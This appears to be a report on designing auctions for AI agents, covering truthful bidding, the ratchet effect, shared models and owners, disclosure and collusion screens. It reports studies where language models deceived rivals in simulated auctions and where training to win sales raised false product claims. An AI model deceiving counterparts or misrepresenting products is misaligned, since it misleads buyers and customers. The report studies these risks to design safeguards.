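Truthful bidding is harder when nobody knows the item's value. In *How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium*, ChatGPT and DeepSeek agents bid too high when their own estimates were high, and so suffered the winner's curse described earlier. Feedback about past auctions reduced the problem.

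Some auctions let bidders talk as well as bid. In simulated art auctions, *Do Language Models Deceive?* found deceptive behaviour in 44% of competitive interactions, although nobody had told the models to deceive. For example, models pretended not to be interested while their private reasoning showed that they were. The models labelled these tactics themselves, so the 44% is a rough figure. A sealed bid without a free-text message would remove most opportunities for this behaviour.

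### Training that rewards winning

Agents may also learn dishonest habits if developers train them to win customers. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write competing sales pitches for real electronics products. Twenty simulated customers chose between the pitches, and El and Zou trained the models on the winning ones. In a second training method, the models also learned to predict what customers thought of each pitch. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

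With the second method, Llama's pitches beat those of the untrained version about 56% of the time, with both simulated customers and human participants. The share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, a 14% relative increase. The paper's headline pairs this increase with a 6.3% gain in sales, but the sales figure comes from the first method, which raised misrepresentation by 5.7%.

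Qwen's results are more worrying in one respect, because the first method made false claims more common even though they seem to have brought the model almost no advantage. Its misrepresentation rate rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, while its sales barely improved.

El and Zou trained the models to write social media posts that simulated readers preferred. The share of Qwen's posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to as much as 4.79%, while Llama's share fell from 7.78% to 5.53% with the same method.

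Most of the pitches contained no detected misrepresentation even after training. The experiment involved no prices or costs, so it doesn't show that such training makes agents bid below cost. It still supports concern about free-text proposals, because a developer that rewards an agent for winning jobs may get more false claims without asking for them.

### When today's bid sets tomorrow's price

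The proof that bidding truthfully is the best strategy applies to a single auction. If the buyer uses today's bids to set later prices, an honest agent can lose future profit. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

Suppose B competes with A for ten tasks under the second-price rule. Each task costs B $1, and A always bids $2. After the first task, the buyer caps the price of the other nine at 20% above B's first bid. If B honestly bids $1, it receives $2 for the first task and $1.20 for each of the others, for a total profit of $1 + 9 × $0.20 = $2.80.

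If B bids $1.90 instead, it still wins the first task and receives $2. The maximum price becomes $2.28, which is too high to affect the payment, so B makes $1 on every task and $10 in total. B would gain from exaggerating even if it lost the first task as a result, because it would still earn $9 from the remaining nine.

The same problem arises if the buyer cuts an agent's token budget whenever the agent finishes a job using few tokens. An agent that expects more work then has a reason to waste tokens.

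The buyer can avoid the ratchet effect by announcing its maximum prices before the first auction, or by setting each agent's maximum from other agents' bids. Aggarwal and colleagues similarly require that the timing of their switch between auction rules not depend on the bids. But an operator may not believe a promise to ignore past bids, because the buyer gains by breaking it. A third party could run the auctions and tell the buyer only who won and what to pay, although under the first-price rule the payment would reveal the winning bid.

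The effect is weaker when agents do not expect to meet the same buyer again. The truthfulness result that Gemp and colleagues rely on assumes that agents consider only the current transaction, which is not true of an agent that keeps a long-term record and plans ahead.

### A trial before opening the market

A buyer can test a price rule by giving agents artificial costs. The buyer tells each agent what a task costs, subtracts that amount from the agent's earnings, and compares the agent's bid with the assigned cost. Agents don't have to predict their token use, so the test separates dishonest or mistaken bidding from errors in prediction. Some runs should keep costs fixed and others should redraw them for every task, because the learning results above depend on whether costs change.

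The buyer should also check that its software reads the bids correctly. In the first run of the experiment in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, the program took the first number in a model's reply as its bid, even when that number was part of the reasoning. The error made Llama 4 Scout look less truthful than it was.

Deliberately giving agents false information can show whether lying is profitable. Kolumbus and Nisan gave one agent a series of false values, let the agents learn over 50,000 auctions, and calculated the owner's profit from its true value. A buyer can do the same with costs. If an owner whose true cost is $2.60 earns more by reporting $2.00 to its agent, owners have a reason to lie. The trial should also include a bidder programmed to ask for 20% too much, to confirm that the measurements can detect overbidding.

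The next step is to change the rivals after the agents have learned, because agents that look truthful against familiar rivals may stop being truthful when a new competitor enters. The buyer can replace one rival with a different model, remove one, or add a bidder that chooses at random. *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, 2026) found that a simple trial-and-error bidder did much worse outside the environment where it had learned, while a language-model bidder kept trading successfully.

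The buyer can test for the ratchet effect by running the same auctions in two versions, one with maximum prices fixed in advance and one with maximum prices based on earlier bids. If agents ask for more in the second version, the difference measures how much they exaggerate to protect future prices.

The trial also has to last long enough for bids to settle. Banchio and Skrzypacz counted a run as settled only if each agent's preferred bid had stayed the same for the last 1,000 auctions. Shah and colleagues gave their language models 15 rounds. That may be enough to show whether a model understands the rules, but not where its bids would settle after months of trading. Their experiments cost up to 40 cents per auction, so a run of a million auctions could cost as much as $400,000. Simple learning programs are a cheaper way to look for slow changes. Shorter runs with the actual language models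 can then show whether they react the same way.

Auctions within a run are not independent, because the agents keep reacting to each other. The buyer should therefore reset the agents before each run and treat the run's average price as one observation. If those averages have a standard deviation of 10 cents, the buyer needs about 63 runs of each price rule to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-cent difference between the rules.

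## Counting bidders that share a model or an owner

Under the price rules described so far, competition from rivals holds the price down. When every agent is certain to complete the ten-dollar task, B, whose cost is $1, wins under the second-price rule and receives $2, because A asks for $2. If one operator owns both agents, it can have A ask for $5 instead, and the buyer still sees three bids. B then receives the $3 that C asks for, which raises the operator's profit from $1 to $2.

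The first-price rule has the same weakness. With costs spread evenly between $0 and $4, B's best bid against two independent rivals was $2. If A and B have the same owner, B only has to beat C, and its best bid rises to $2.50 as long as C keeps bidding as before.

### Who decides the bids and who gains

| Link between the bidders | Who decides the bids | Who gains from a higher price |
|---|---|---|
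| One operator runs several agents | The operator | The operator, whichever of its agents wins |
| Several operators rent one model | Each operator, through its own instructions and tools | The operator that wins; the provider only if it can then charge more |
| Several operators use one bidding service | The service | The client that wins, and the service if it takes a share |
| The bidders only resemble each other | Each operator | The operator that wins |

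When one owner or bidding service controls several bids, the buyer should count them as one. Operators that rent the same model still choose their own margins, but their agents may bid alike without anyone intending it. This can cost the buyer money because similar bids are less likely to include an unusually low one. Suppose two agents each ask for between $2 and $3, with every price in that range equally likely. If their bids are unrelated, the lower one averages $2.33. If they always ask for the same amount, it averages $2.50.

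Bidders that share a model may also come to share a bidding service. If a provider sells a finished bidding agent and operators leave its pricing instructions unchanged, the provider in effect decides their bids. A provider that tuned the agent to raise its customers' total profit would have a reason to stop them from undercutting each other.

### How alike two copies of one model bid

*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) provides the best measurement of this so far. The study used twenty models from nineteen developers, each under three prompts, for a total of 60 agents. The agents bid for simulated orders in a first-price auction that the highest bid won. They played 200 rounds at each of five settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is.

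Even unrelated agents' bids for the same order tend to move together, because some orders are worth more to everyone. The researchers therefore predicted each agent's bids from six public features of the order, such as its size and urgency, and compared only the parts these features did not explain. A correlation of 1 between two agents means that these unexplained parts always rise and fall together, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

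| Temperature | Two deployments of one model | 95% confidence interval | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | +0.070 | −0.025 to +0.154 | +0.006 |
| 0.3 | +0.053 | +0.030 to +0.078 | +0.0001 |
| 0.6 | +0.009 | −0.025 to +0.031 | +0.002 |
| 1.0 | −0.008 | −0.032 to +0.014 | +0.001 |
| 1.4 | −0.004 | −0.024 to +0.015 | −0.001 |

The effect is small, since a correlation of 0.053 means that one agent's unexplained bids account for about 0.3% of the variation in the other's. The correlation also varies between developers, from +0.17 to −0.05, and the interval excludes zero only at a temperature of 0.3. The decline with temperature is better supported, since chance would rarely produce a trend that strong (p = 0.002). At a temperature of 1, where a model samples from its own probabilities unchanged, the correlation had disappeared.

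To estimate roughly what such a link would cost a buyer, suppose two agents compete for a job and the unexplained part of each bid follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 cents. Compared with unrelated bids, a correlation of 0.053 would raise the average lowest bid by less than a cent, a correlation of 0.17 by 2.5 cents, and a perfect correlation by 28 cents.

The result also depends on how much public information the researchers removed. When they used only two of the six features to remove it, the correlation at a temperature of 0.3 was +0.110 for two deployments of one model and +0.023 for different models. A buyer that overlooks something all bidders can see will therefore find correlations between bidders that share only the task.

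Bids for real work could be more alike than bids for simulated orders, because agents on the same model may misjudge the cost or difficulty of the same tasks. Xu and colleagues contrast their result with a study by Spiro, which found correlations of 0.77 to 0.78 between the errors of independently developed models on forecasting questions. They suggest that models agree more on forecasts because forecasts have a true answer to approach, whereas bidding leaves more room for individual strategy. Bidding in a task auction involves both estimating a true answer, such as the task's cost, and choosing a strategy. But real operators differ in tools and costs as well as prompts, which should make their bids less alike.

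Checking each bidder's prices separately can miss dependence between bidders, because two bidders can each ask ordinary prices while their bids rise and fall together.

On this evidence, a buyer should count operators that rent the same model as separate bidders. The buyer should still record which model each one uses, because the next generation of agents may behave differently.

### Measuring concentration

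The usual measure of how concentrated a market is, the Herfindahl index, adds up the squares of the bidders' shares:

*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

*H* is 1 if one bidder has the whole market and 1/*n* if *n* bidders have equal shares, so 1/*H* gives the equivalent number of equal-sized bidders for any value of the index.

Suppose five agents, P, Q, R, S and T, each win 20% of the work. One operator owns P and Q. R and S belong to different operators that use the same bidding service. Every agent except T runs on the same model.

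| Unit of counting | Shares | Index | Equal-sized bidders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 20%, 20%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 0.20 | 5.0 |
| Operator | 40%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| Whoever decides the bids | 40%, 40%, 20% | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| Model | 80%, 20% | 0.68 | 1.5 |

To judge competition, the buyer should count the separate parties that decide the bids. Counting by model shows how much of the work would stop or cost more if one provider had an outage or raised its prices.

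The index may not reflect agents that never win. If B wins every job, the index is 1 whether A is an independent rival that holds the price at $2 or a sister agent that lets it rise to $3. The buyer should therefore also count the independent bidders in each auction.

Xu and colleagues show how much it can matter whether bidders in a working market are counted by identity or by operator. On Ethereum, a blockchain, companies called block builders assemble transactions into blocks and bid for the right to add them to the chain. Builders often bid under several identities, and one operator had six. The builders do not run language models, so their bids are not evidence of how AI agents behave.

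In one day of records, the concentration index was 0.066 when the researchers counted 40 identities separately and 0.228 when they grouped them into 23 operators. Those values are equivalent to about 15 and about four equal-sized bidders. Also grouping builders whose bids moved closely together left 20 units and raised the index to 0.278. The index is based on how often each bidder held the leading bid, which may differ from its share of the blocks sold.

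Similar bids can help a buyer find undeclared common owners. Pairs of builders with the same known operator had a median correlation of 0.906, and ranking pairs by correlation separated them from other pairs with an AUROC of 0.95. But those pairs came from only six operators, and the 95% interval runs from 0.75 to 0.99.

Similar bids are a poor substitute for ownership records. When Xu and colleagues grouped builders by their bids alone, the index rose by 42% to 143%, depending on the settings. One setting split one operator's five identities across groups and merged two operators that the ownership records listed separately.

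Some builders with no known link also bid alike. After the researchers removed pairs known to share an operator, one in twenty of the remaining pairs still had a correlation above 0.81. Removing pairs that bid at nearly the same time lowered that threshold to 0.50. Some of the remaining pairs may have had a common owner, because the ownership records covered only half of the builders. For a fixed set of pairs, using thirty times as many auctions greatly reduced the correlations expected by chance but left the highest observed ones almost unchanged, at around 0.9. Close resemblance is therefore a reason to ask two bidders about their owners, but the pairwise tests covered in the next section cannot show on their own whether the bidders share one.

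### Agencies that bid for competing clients

There is little evidence yet on bidding services for AI agents, but search advertising is a close human parallel. Advertisers bid for slots on a results page, and many leave the bidding to an agency that also works for their competitors.

Decarolis and Rovigatti (2019), in *From Mad Men to Maths Men*, give an example of a second-price auction for one ad slot. Three advertisers bid 4, 3 and 1, so the highest bidder wins and pays 3. If the top two use the same agency, the agency can hold back the bid of 3, and the winner pays 1. The client whose bid was held back loses nothing, because it would not have won anyway.

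Decarolis, Goldmanis and Penta (2020), in *Marketing Agencies and Collusive Bidding in Online Ad Auctions*, analysed auctions with several slots. In their model, an agency maximises its clients' total profit but must leave each client at least as well off as if that client had bid alone. In the main example, five advertisers value a click at 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and four slots bring 20, 10, 5 and 2 clicks.

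With five independent bidders, the search engine earns 96 under VCG, the extension of the second-price rule to several items. Suppose one agency represents the advertisers that value a click at 5 and 3, and it lowers the second client's bid from 3 to just above 2. That client keeps its slot, but the two advertisers above it each pay 5 less, and revenue falls to 86. Those two are the agency's top client and an outsider, which gains just as much and so has no reason to complain.

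Google instead charged each advertiser the next-highest bid for every click. With the same two clients, the agency could cut revenue to 82. When the agency lowers the bid of its lower-ranked client, the independent advertiser ranked between the two clients also lowers its bid, from 3.15 to 2.80.

When one agency represents four of the five advertisers, revenue falls to 60. Splitting those clients between two agencies, one with the top two and one with the bottom two, restores some competition. Decarolis and colleagues put the resulting revenue at 88, but their own formula gives 78, because the agency with the top two clients would lower its second client's bid as well. If one agency instead has the first and fourth advertisers and the other has the second and fifth, no stable set of bids exists, and prices may rise and fall in cycles.

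An agency whose software maximises its clients' joint profit will coordinate their bids even if the clients don't ask for it or know about it.

Evidence from real auctions suggests that the effect can be large. Decarolis and Rovigatti combined records of about 6,000 large US advertisers with data on nearly 40 million Google keyword auctions from 2014 to 2017. Agencies handled about 75% of the slots, and most of these agencies belonged to one of seven networks. To separate the effect of concentration from other changes in demand, the study used the networks' 21 acquisitions and two sales of agencies. In markets affected by a merger, the Herfindahl index rose by an average of 0.0245 on the scale used above, or 245 points on the scale where a monopoly scores 10,000. A merger of two firms with 11% of a market each would cause about the same rise. Google's revenue in the affected markets fell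 by an estimated 11.3%, mainly because it earned less per click.

That estimate covers everything the larger networks did, which could include holding back bids, dividing keywords among their clients, or using better software. It also measures a short-run effect, before Google responded by, for example, changing its reserve prices. An AI bidding service could coordinate bids more easily than an agency if it sets every client's price with one program and has access to every client's costs. A service that only passes on prices its clients have chosen could not coordinate them.

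### How procurement law treats related bidders

US federal buyers ask bidders to sign the *Certificate of Independent Price Determination* (1985). The bidder certifies that it has not consulted, communicated or agreed with a competitor about its prices, its intention to bid or its pricing methods for the purpose of restricting competition, and that it has not tried to persuade anyone else to bid or stay out for that purpose. It also certifies that it will not knowingly reveal its prices to competitors before the buyer opens the bids, or before the award if the contract is negotiated. The regulation's *Solicitation provision* requires the certificate for most fixed-price contracts, but not for small purchases under simplified procedures.

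This wording fits an agreement between rivals better than a shared bidding service. Two operators that use the same service could both sign honestly, because they have not spoken to each other or set out to restrict competition. Decarolis and Rovigatti likewise note that common bidding agents are not illegal in themselves under US or EU antitrust law, because each agency is an independent company that decides alone how to bid. They could become illegal if competitors agreed to hire the same agency to coordinate their prices.

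The certificate's signature requirement is more useful for agent auctions. The signer must either be responsible for the bidder's prices or name the people who are and have their written authority. If the same name appears on two bids, the buyer knows that one person decided both.

EU law deals more directly with related bidders, and it does not allow a buyer to exclude them automatically. In the Lloyd's of London case, an Italian public buyer excluded two Lloyd's insurance syndicates because the same Lloyd's representative had signed both tenders, as Mondaq's *CJEU Lloyd's of London v Arpacal* recounts. The EU Court of Justice ruled that the shared signature was not enough to exclude them. The buyer needs "unambiguous evidence" that the syndicates did not prepare their tenders independently, as Sanchez-Graells explains in *Interesting case on functional approach to multiple bidding and exclusion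 of tenderers*.

The second ruling, Ecoservice projektai, concerned a Lithuanian waste contract. Two companies from one corporate group submitted separate bids, and a losing bidder argued that this broke procurement and competition rules, according to Mondaq's *Corporate group companies tendering separately in public tenders*. The Court decided that related bidders do not have to volunteer their links, but Clyde & Co's *Dealing with intra group multiple bidders in procurement* notes that the buyer can require them to do so in the terms of the tender. A buyer with evidence that the bids may not be independent has to investigate, and it cannot award the contract to related bidders if it finds that their bids were not independent.

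A later case most closely resembles one operator with several agents. ICLR's *Landkreis Aichach-Friedberg v J Sch Omnibusunternehmen and another* (2022) describes a trader who bid for a bus contract and also bid on behalf of a bus company that the trader managed and wholly owned. When the case returned to Germany in January 2023, a Bavarian court held that affiliated companies forming one economic unit must prepare their bids independently or face exclusion, as Luther's *BayObLG implements the ECJ's landmark decision on parallel participation of bidders* reports.

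Two bids can hardly be independent if one person decides both, or if they come from one operator's agents that share cost records and a profit target. Agents from separate divisions of a large firm might count as independent if neither division could see the other's bids, though the parent company would still gain if they stopped undercutting each other.

Assessing bidders case by case is practical for a waste contract but not for a ten-dollar task. If checking a bidder's links takes half an hour of staff time at $40 an hour, the check costs $20, twice what the task is worth. A platform can instead check each operator once, when the operator registers, and spread the $20 over all of that operator's later bids, which comes to 2 cents a bid over 1,000 bids.

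### A disclosure form for agent auctions

Ecoservice projektai suggests starting with questions about links between bidders, because related bidders may stay silent unless the buyer asks. An operator could answer the following questions at registration and update the answers whenever they change.

| Question for the operator | How the platform uses the answer |
|---|---|
| Who keeps the agent's profit, and who owns or controls that person or firm? | It counts bids with a common owner as one unless the operator shows that they are independent |
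| Which other agents in this market do you own, control or profit from? | It compares the answer with the accounts that receive payment |
| Who sets the price: you, your agent or an outside service? | It counts bids as one if the same service sets them |
| Does that service act for other bidders here, and can it use their costs or bids? | It decides whether the service can coordinate its clients |
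| Which provider, model and temperature does the agent use? | It tracks dependence on each model but keeps counting the bids separately |
| Who wrote the agent's pricing instructions? | It looks for operators that have left a shared default unchanged |
| Have you or your agent exchanged prices, plans to bid or pricing methods with another bidder? | It investigates before making an award |
| Which person is responsible for these answers? | It knows whom to question, and whether the same person answers for several bidders |

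The question about contacts should cover the agent as well as its operator. The US certificate forbids a bidder from "knowingly" revealing its prices, but an operator may not know what its agent has told other agents. The platform could require operators to keep their agents' messages for a fixed period so it can check the answer later.

The answers affect how many bids the buyer can count as independent. Suppose A and B name the same bidding service and C names none. If A's and B's operators set their own prices and the service only submits them, the buyer has three independent bids. If the service sets the prices, the buyer has two and may want to invite another bidder before the auction closes. Whether to also limit the number of bids per owner is a question of auction design.

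The platform should hide each bidder's answers from the other bidders. An agent that learns it has only one independent rival can ask for more, as B did when its best bid rose from $2 to $2.50. Bidders could also coordinate more easily if they knew which rivals use the same service or model.

An operator can lie on the form, and some answers are easier to check than others. The platform knows which account it pays, though an operator could open accounts in other people's names. If the platform can query the agent, it can test which model is answering, though this test has the same limits as other such audits. There is not yet a widely accepted way to prove who operates an agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report prepared for the Australian government, lists agent identity standards among the gaps that researchers and standards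 bodies still have to fill. Until they do, disclosure will work best on platforms that can require it for entry and where several organisations' agents already operate under agreed rules.

The platform can also punish an operator for a specific false statement on the form, for instance by keeping its registration deposit. Under the second-price rule, an operator that hid its ownership of both A and B for 200 tasks would gain $200, so the deposit would have to be more than $200.

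## Screening bid records for signs of collusion

Operators that lie about their links and separate owners that secretly agree on prices will get past a disclosure form, but both can leave traces in their bids. In bid rigging, supposed rivals decide in advance who will win, and the others stay out or submit cover bids meant to lose. A screen is a statistic that a buyer or competition authority computes from bid records to find auctions or bidders worth investigating. The OECD's *Data Screening Tools in Competition Investigations* (2022) notes that screens rarely prove a violation. Authorities mostly use them to open cases or decide which to pursue first.

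### Records and a comparison group

Most screens need the losing bids, but some national procurement platforms record only the winning ones. The OECD reproduces a list of what an ideal database would hold, including the price and exact time of every bid, each bidder's permanent identifier and beneficial owners, the buyer's own price estimate, subcontractors and their shares, and changes to the contract after the award. Subcontracts matter because a cartel can use them to pay the members that agreed to lose.

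An agent market should also keep withdrawn bids, the task description, each agent's model, the token price on the day of the bid, and the text of each proposal. Brazil's competition authority looks for similar wording in rival bids, but that is weaker evidence of collusion between agents, because two agents running on the same model may write similar text without any contact.

The buyer then needs a comparison group to judge whether the spread of bids is unusually low. Researchers usually compare auctions from the period of a proven cartel with later auctions in the same market, but this comparison can mislead if the cartel survives. *Catching Bid-rigging Cartels with Graph Attention Neural Networks* (Imhof, Viklund and Huber, 2025) cites an analysis of two markets in Okinawa, Japan, that classified 30% of tenders in one and 40% in the other as collusive even after the cartel period.

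A new agent market has no proven cartel to use as a reference. The best comparison for suspect auctions is therefore a set of auctions among operators that share no bidding service and that the platform has checked are separately owned. The two sets should match in task type, price rule, number of bidders and number of bidders paying the same token price.

### The spread of bids and the gap below the losers

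The simplest screen is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the bids divided by their average. Bids of 90, 100 and 112 have a standard deviation of 11.0 and an average of 100.7, so the coefficient is about 11%. For bids of 100, 103 and 104, it is about 2%. Cartels tend to produce low coefficients because members know the agreed winning price and place their cover bids not far above it.

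Cover bids also have to be clearly higher than the winning bid, so that the chosen firm wins. Normalised distance divides the gap between the two lowest bids by the average gap between neighbouring bids. Relative distance divides the same gap by the standard deviation of the losing bids. *Machine learning with screens for detecting bid-rigging cartels* (Huber and Imhof, 2019) calculated these measures for 584 Swiss tenders, mostly for road construction and maintenance.

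| Screen | Bids of 90, 100, 112 | Bids of 100, 103, 104 | Swiss average under competition | Swiss average under cartels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of variation | 10.9% | 2.0% | 8.1% | 3.4% |
| Normalised distance | 0.91 | 1.50 | 1.01 | 2.23 |
| Relative distance | 1.18 | 4.24 | 0.83 | 2.69 |

The plain percentage gap between the two lowest bids was much less useful. It averaged 3.9% under cartels and 4.9% under competition.

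Three honest agents could easily submit bids of 100, 103 and 104, which look rigged by all three measures in the table. Suppose three operators rent the same model at $5 per million tokens, and their agents expect a job to take 160,000, 164,800 and 166,400 tokens. Their expected costs are 80.0, 82.4 and 83.2 cents. If each adds a 25% margin, they bid 100, 103 and 104 cents.

Road builders differ in their equipment, wages and distance from the site, whereas these agents buy the same input at the same price and differ only in how much of it they expect to use. So their bids would be close even if the weak same-model correlation described earlier were zero.

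The coefficient of variation also does not measure the price level. Bids of $3.00, $3.09 and $3.12 for the same job would have the same coefficient, but the winner's margin would be 275% instead of 25%. A platform that knows token prices and has the bills from similar jobs can estimate that margin. Competition among similar agents should produce close bids with a small margin, so the platform should investigate close bids only when the margin is unusually high.

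### Missing near-winning bids

Chassang and co-authors studied the gap around the winning bid across many auctions. *Detecting bid-rigging coalitions in different countries and auction formats* (Imhof and Wallimann, 2021) explains their method, which subtracts the lowest rival bid from each bidder's own bid. The result is negative for a winner and positive for a loser. Independent bidders should sometimes win or lose narrowly, so some results should be close to zero. When bidders collude, those near-zero results tend to be missing.

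Suppose an agent with a cost of 80 cents bids $1.00 in 100 first-price auctions. It wins 40, and in those 40 the next-lowest bid is never below $1.03. If it had bid $1.02 each time, it would have won the same jobs and made a profit of $8.80 instead of $8.00. An independent bidder that knew this would raise its price. A cartel member might keep the gap, because it lets the agreed winner win even if someone makes a small bidding mistake.

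The test has limits in agent markets. Under the second-price rule, a winner gains nothing by raising its bid, so a wide gap is not suspicious. Under the first-price rule, an agent may not know how far it could have raised its price if the market hides losing bids. An agent that rounds its prices will also leave gaps. Round numbers seem a poor warning sign for software, which may round by default, though some researchers treat them as one on the theory that cartels choose them to avoid misunderstandings.

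Ortner, Chassang and colleagues (2022) call a test safe if competitive firms almost always pass it, given enough data, whatever the economic conditions. They show that screening with safe tests is better than doing nothing, because it does not hurt competitive industries or create new ways to collude. In some settings, such screening makes all collusion break down. A low-spread screen is not safe when bidders share a token price, since honest agents can fail it repeatedly. The near-win test is closer to safe, but only for bidders that know how to pursue profit.

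### Rotation, stable shares and related bids

Members of some cartels take turns winning. Alternating wins are not enough to show collusion, because an honest bidder that has just won a job may be too busy to bid low for the next. The OECD describes a method called regression discontinuity that avoids this problem by using only near-ties. When two independent bidders submit almost equal bids, each should be about equally likely to win.

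Suppose 200 auctions each end in a near-tie between the winner of the previous job and one other bidder. The previous winner should win about 100 of them, and chance would rarely produce fewer than 86 or more than 114. If the previous winner wins only 60, the bidders may be taking turns, while 140 wins may mean the others are leaving the work to whoever already has it.

Other cartels divide the work by agreed shares. The Finnish road-building cartel allocated nearly all contracts this way, according to Imhof and colleagues. If three equally good agents compete for 100 jobs a month and each job's winner is random, an agent's monthly share has a standard deviation of about 4.7 percentage points. Monthly shares that stay within one point of 33% for a year are too steady to be chance.

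The buyer should calculate shares separately for each type of task. If two agents agree that one will take all the programming and the other all the writing, their overall shares may not change.

A weak connection to costs can also reveal cover bids, since a bidder that doesn't intend to do the work has no need to price it carefully. The economists Robert Porter and Douglas Zona pioneered screens that examine how firms' bids respond to their costs. Bajari and Ye later proposed two tests for pairs of bidders. The first, like Xu and colleagues' comparison of agents, checks whether two firms' bids are still related after accounting for public cost information. The second checks whether the two firms respond to costs in the same way, as independent competitors should.

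These tests need good cost data. If a rise in a provider's token price is overlooked, all the agents that use that provider will look suspicious. Testing every pair of agents also produces many false alarms. A market with 100 agents has 4,950 pairs, so a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 250 of them even if every agent were honest. The tests can also miss cartels. Imhof and Wallimann cite an earlier study in which Bajari and Ye's tests failed to flag many colluding pairs in the Swiss canton of Ticino, where simpler screens worked well.

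A market that records only who won and who lost can be screened for firms that bid unusually often and never win. Genicolo-Martins and Azevedo, in *Screening for Bid Rigging with Frequent Losers in Public Procurement*, tested this on 4.5 million items bought by São Paulo's government. Measured against records from competition cases, the screen had an AUROC of 0.94, but only 0.54 among firms that bid about equally often, so most of its success came from how often firms bid. In agent markets, such a screen could flag honest but overpriced agents, because they can bid on everything at almost no cost.

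### Training programs on proven cartels

Each screen detects some kinds of collusion and misses others, so researchers use machine-learning programs to combine several. They take auctions in which it is known whether bidders colluded, train a program on some of them, and test it on the rest. The program's accuracy is the share of test auctions it classifies correctly.

Huber and Imhof used data on four Swiss cartels, with 299 rigged tenders and 285 competitive ones. They trained their models on three-quarters of the tenders, tested them on the rest and repeated the process 100 times. Normalised distance and the coefficient of variation were the most useful screens, but accuracy hardly changed without them because other screens took their place.

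Every bidder in the rigged Swiss tenders belonged to the cartel. When outsiders also bid, the pattern is harder to detect, and Imhof and colleagues cite accuracy of only 61% to 77% in such cases. Imhof and Wallimann address this problem by examining groups of three firms that bid together in at least three tenders, ignoring everyone else's bids. They applied the method to Swiss and Japanese first-price auctions and to Italian auctions under the average-bid rule.

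Fazekas, Tóth and colleagues, in *Public procurement cartels* (2026), studied 73 cartels from seven European countries using the incomplete data that governments usually publish. Losing prices were mostly missing, so the program used clues such as the number of bids, the ratio of the final price to the buyer's estimate, and subcontracting. Very low and very high numbers of bids both raised the predicted risk, which is consistent with cartels either staying out of auctions or filling them with cover bids.

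Imhof and colleagues used a graph neural network, a program that links related auctions and uses evidence from one when classifying another. Links are stronger between auctions that are closer in time and share more bidders. If A, B and C bid in one auction and A, B and D in another, two of the four bidders appear in both, so the overlap is 0.5. An operator could weaken these links by repeatedly changing its agents' names, so an agent market should count shared operators rather than shared agent names.

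| Study | What the program had to classify | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Huber and Imhof | Other tenders from the same four Swiss cartel cases | 84% |
| Imhof and Wallimann | Groups of three bidders in Switzerland, Japan and Italy | About 90% |
| Fazekas and colleagues | Other contracts from a single cartel case | Up to 97% |
| Fazekas and colleagues | Other contracts from the 73 known cartel cases | 84% |
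| Fazekas and colleagues | Cartels missing from the training data | About 72% |
| Fazekas and colleagues | A country missing from the training data | 69–71% |
| Imhof and colleagues | A missing market, among eight in Switzerland and Okinawa | 91% |
| Imhof and colleagues | A missing market, among 12 in several countries | 84% |

The results for unfamiliar cartels are the most relevant to a new market, and they are weaker than they look. In Fazekas and colleagues' data, 58% of the contracts dated from after the cartel period, so a program that never reported a cartel would have been right 58% of the time. When tested on unfamiliar cartels, their two most accurate models wrongly flagged 38% and 43% of competitive contracts.

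Fazekas and colleagues also applied their best model to 3.3 million contracts and concluded that about a third may involve collusion. That conclusion seems much too strong. Rigged contracts made up 42% of the training data, and the model's average risk score for these contracts was 44%, so the score may mostly reflect the training mix. A model that wrongly flags around 40% of honest contracts could also produce such a result in a market with few cartels.

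### When a screen moves to another market

Some screens can detect collusion in countries whose data they were not trained on. In ProMarket, Hermstrüwer and Imhof describe their paper *Cross-Jurisdictional Machine Predictions in Antitrust*, for which they trained models on nearly 30,000 bids from several countries, leaving out one jurisdiction at a time. After training only on foreign data, the models classified nearly 90% of Finnish bids correctly. Accuracy was 76% when each auction was analysed separately, and the improvement came from tracking each firm's behaviour over many auctions.

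Collusion was harder to detect in Japan because its rules set an upper and a lower limit on bids. The limits push honest bids close together, which makes them resemble rigged bids elsewhere, so the models raised many false alarms. The graph network still transferred well between Swiss and Okinawan markets, so the limits don't make every method fail. Agent markets can have the same problem. If a buyer posts a $10 budget and most agents ask for $9 to $10, the bids will be close because of the budget.

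Models can also miss collusion when applied to a different industry from the one they were trained on. Models trained on road building missed collusion in Brazilian oil contracts, where bids varied widely even when firms colluded because the projects were large and varied. On an Ohio school-milk cartel, the models did worse than a coin flip. Its members mostly divided up the market and stayed out of one another's auctions, leaving few cover bids to analyse. Imhof and colleagues' graph network also performed poorly on US milk data.

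A collusion screen built for bug-fix tasks may fail on research tasks, where costs vary more. The platform should check the screen's error rates separately for each type of task. It should also recheck them after changing the price rule or publishing a budget, because either change can alter honest bids.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate screen produces many false alarms when collusion is rare. Suppose 2% of auctions are rigged, and a screen flags 80% of those but also 5% of honest ones. Out of 1,000 auctions, it flags 16 of the 20 rigged ones and 49 of the 980 honest ones, so only 16 of its 65 flags, about one in four, are correct.

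The studies above used samples in which about half of the cases were collusive. Huber and Imhof's program estimates the probability of collusion for each tender and flags the tender if that probability is above a threshold. Applying the program's error rates to a market where only 2% of tenders are rigged gives a much less impressive result.

| Screen | Rigged auctions flagged, out of 20 | Honest auctions flagged, out of 980 | Share of flags that are right |
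|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| Huber and Imhof, threshold of 0.5 | 17 | 176 | 9% |
| Huber and Imhof, threshold of 0.7 | 14 | 98 | 13% |

Examining groups of bidders makes the imbalance worse. If five of 40 agents collude, they can form ten groups of three, while the 35 honest agents can form 6,545. A method that classifies both kinds of group correctly 90% of the time would flag nine of the colluding groups and about 655 of the honest ones. Screening only groups that have bid together several times would reduce both numbers.

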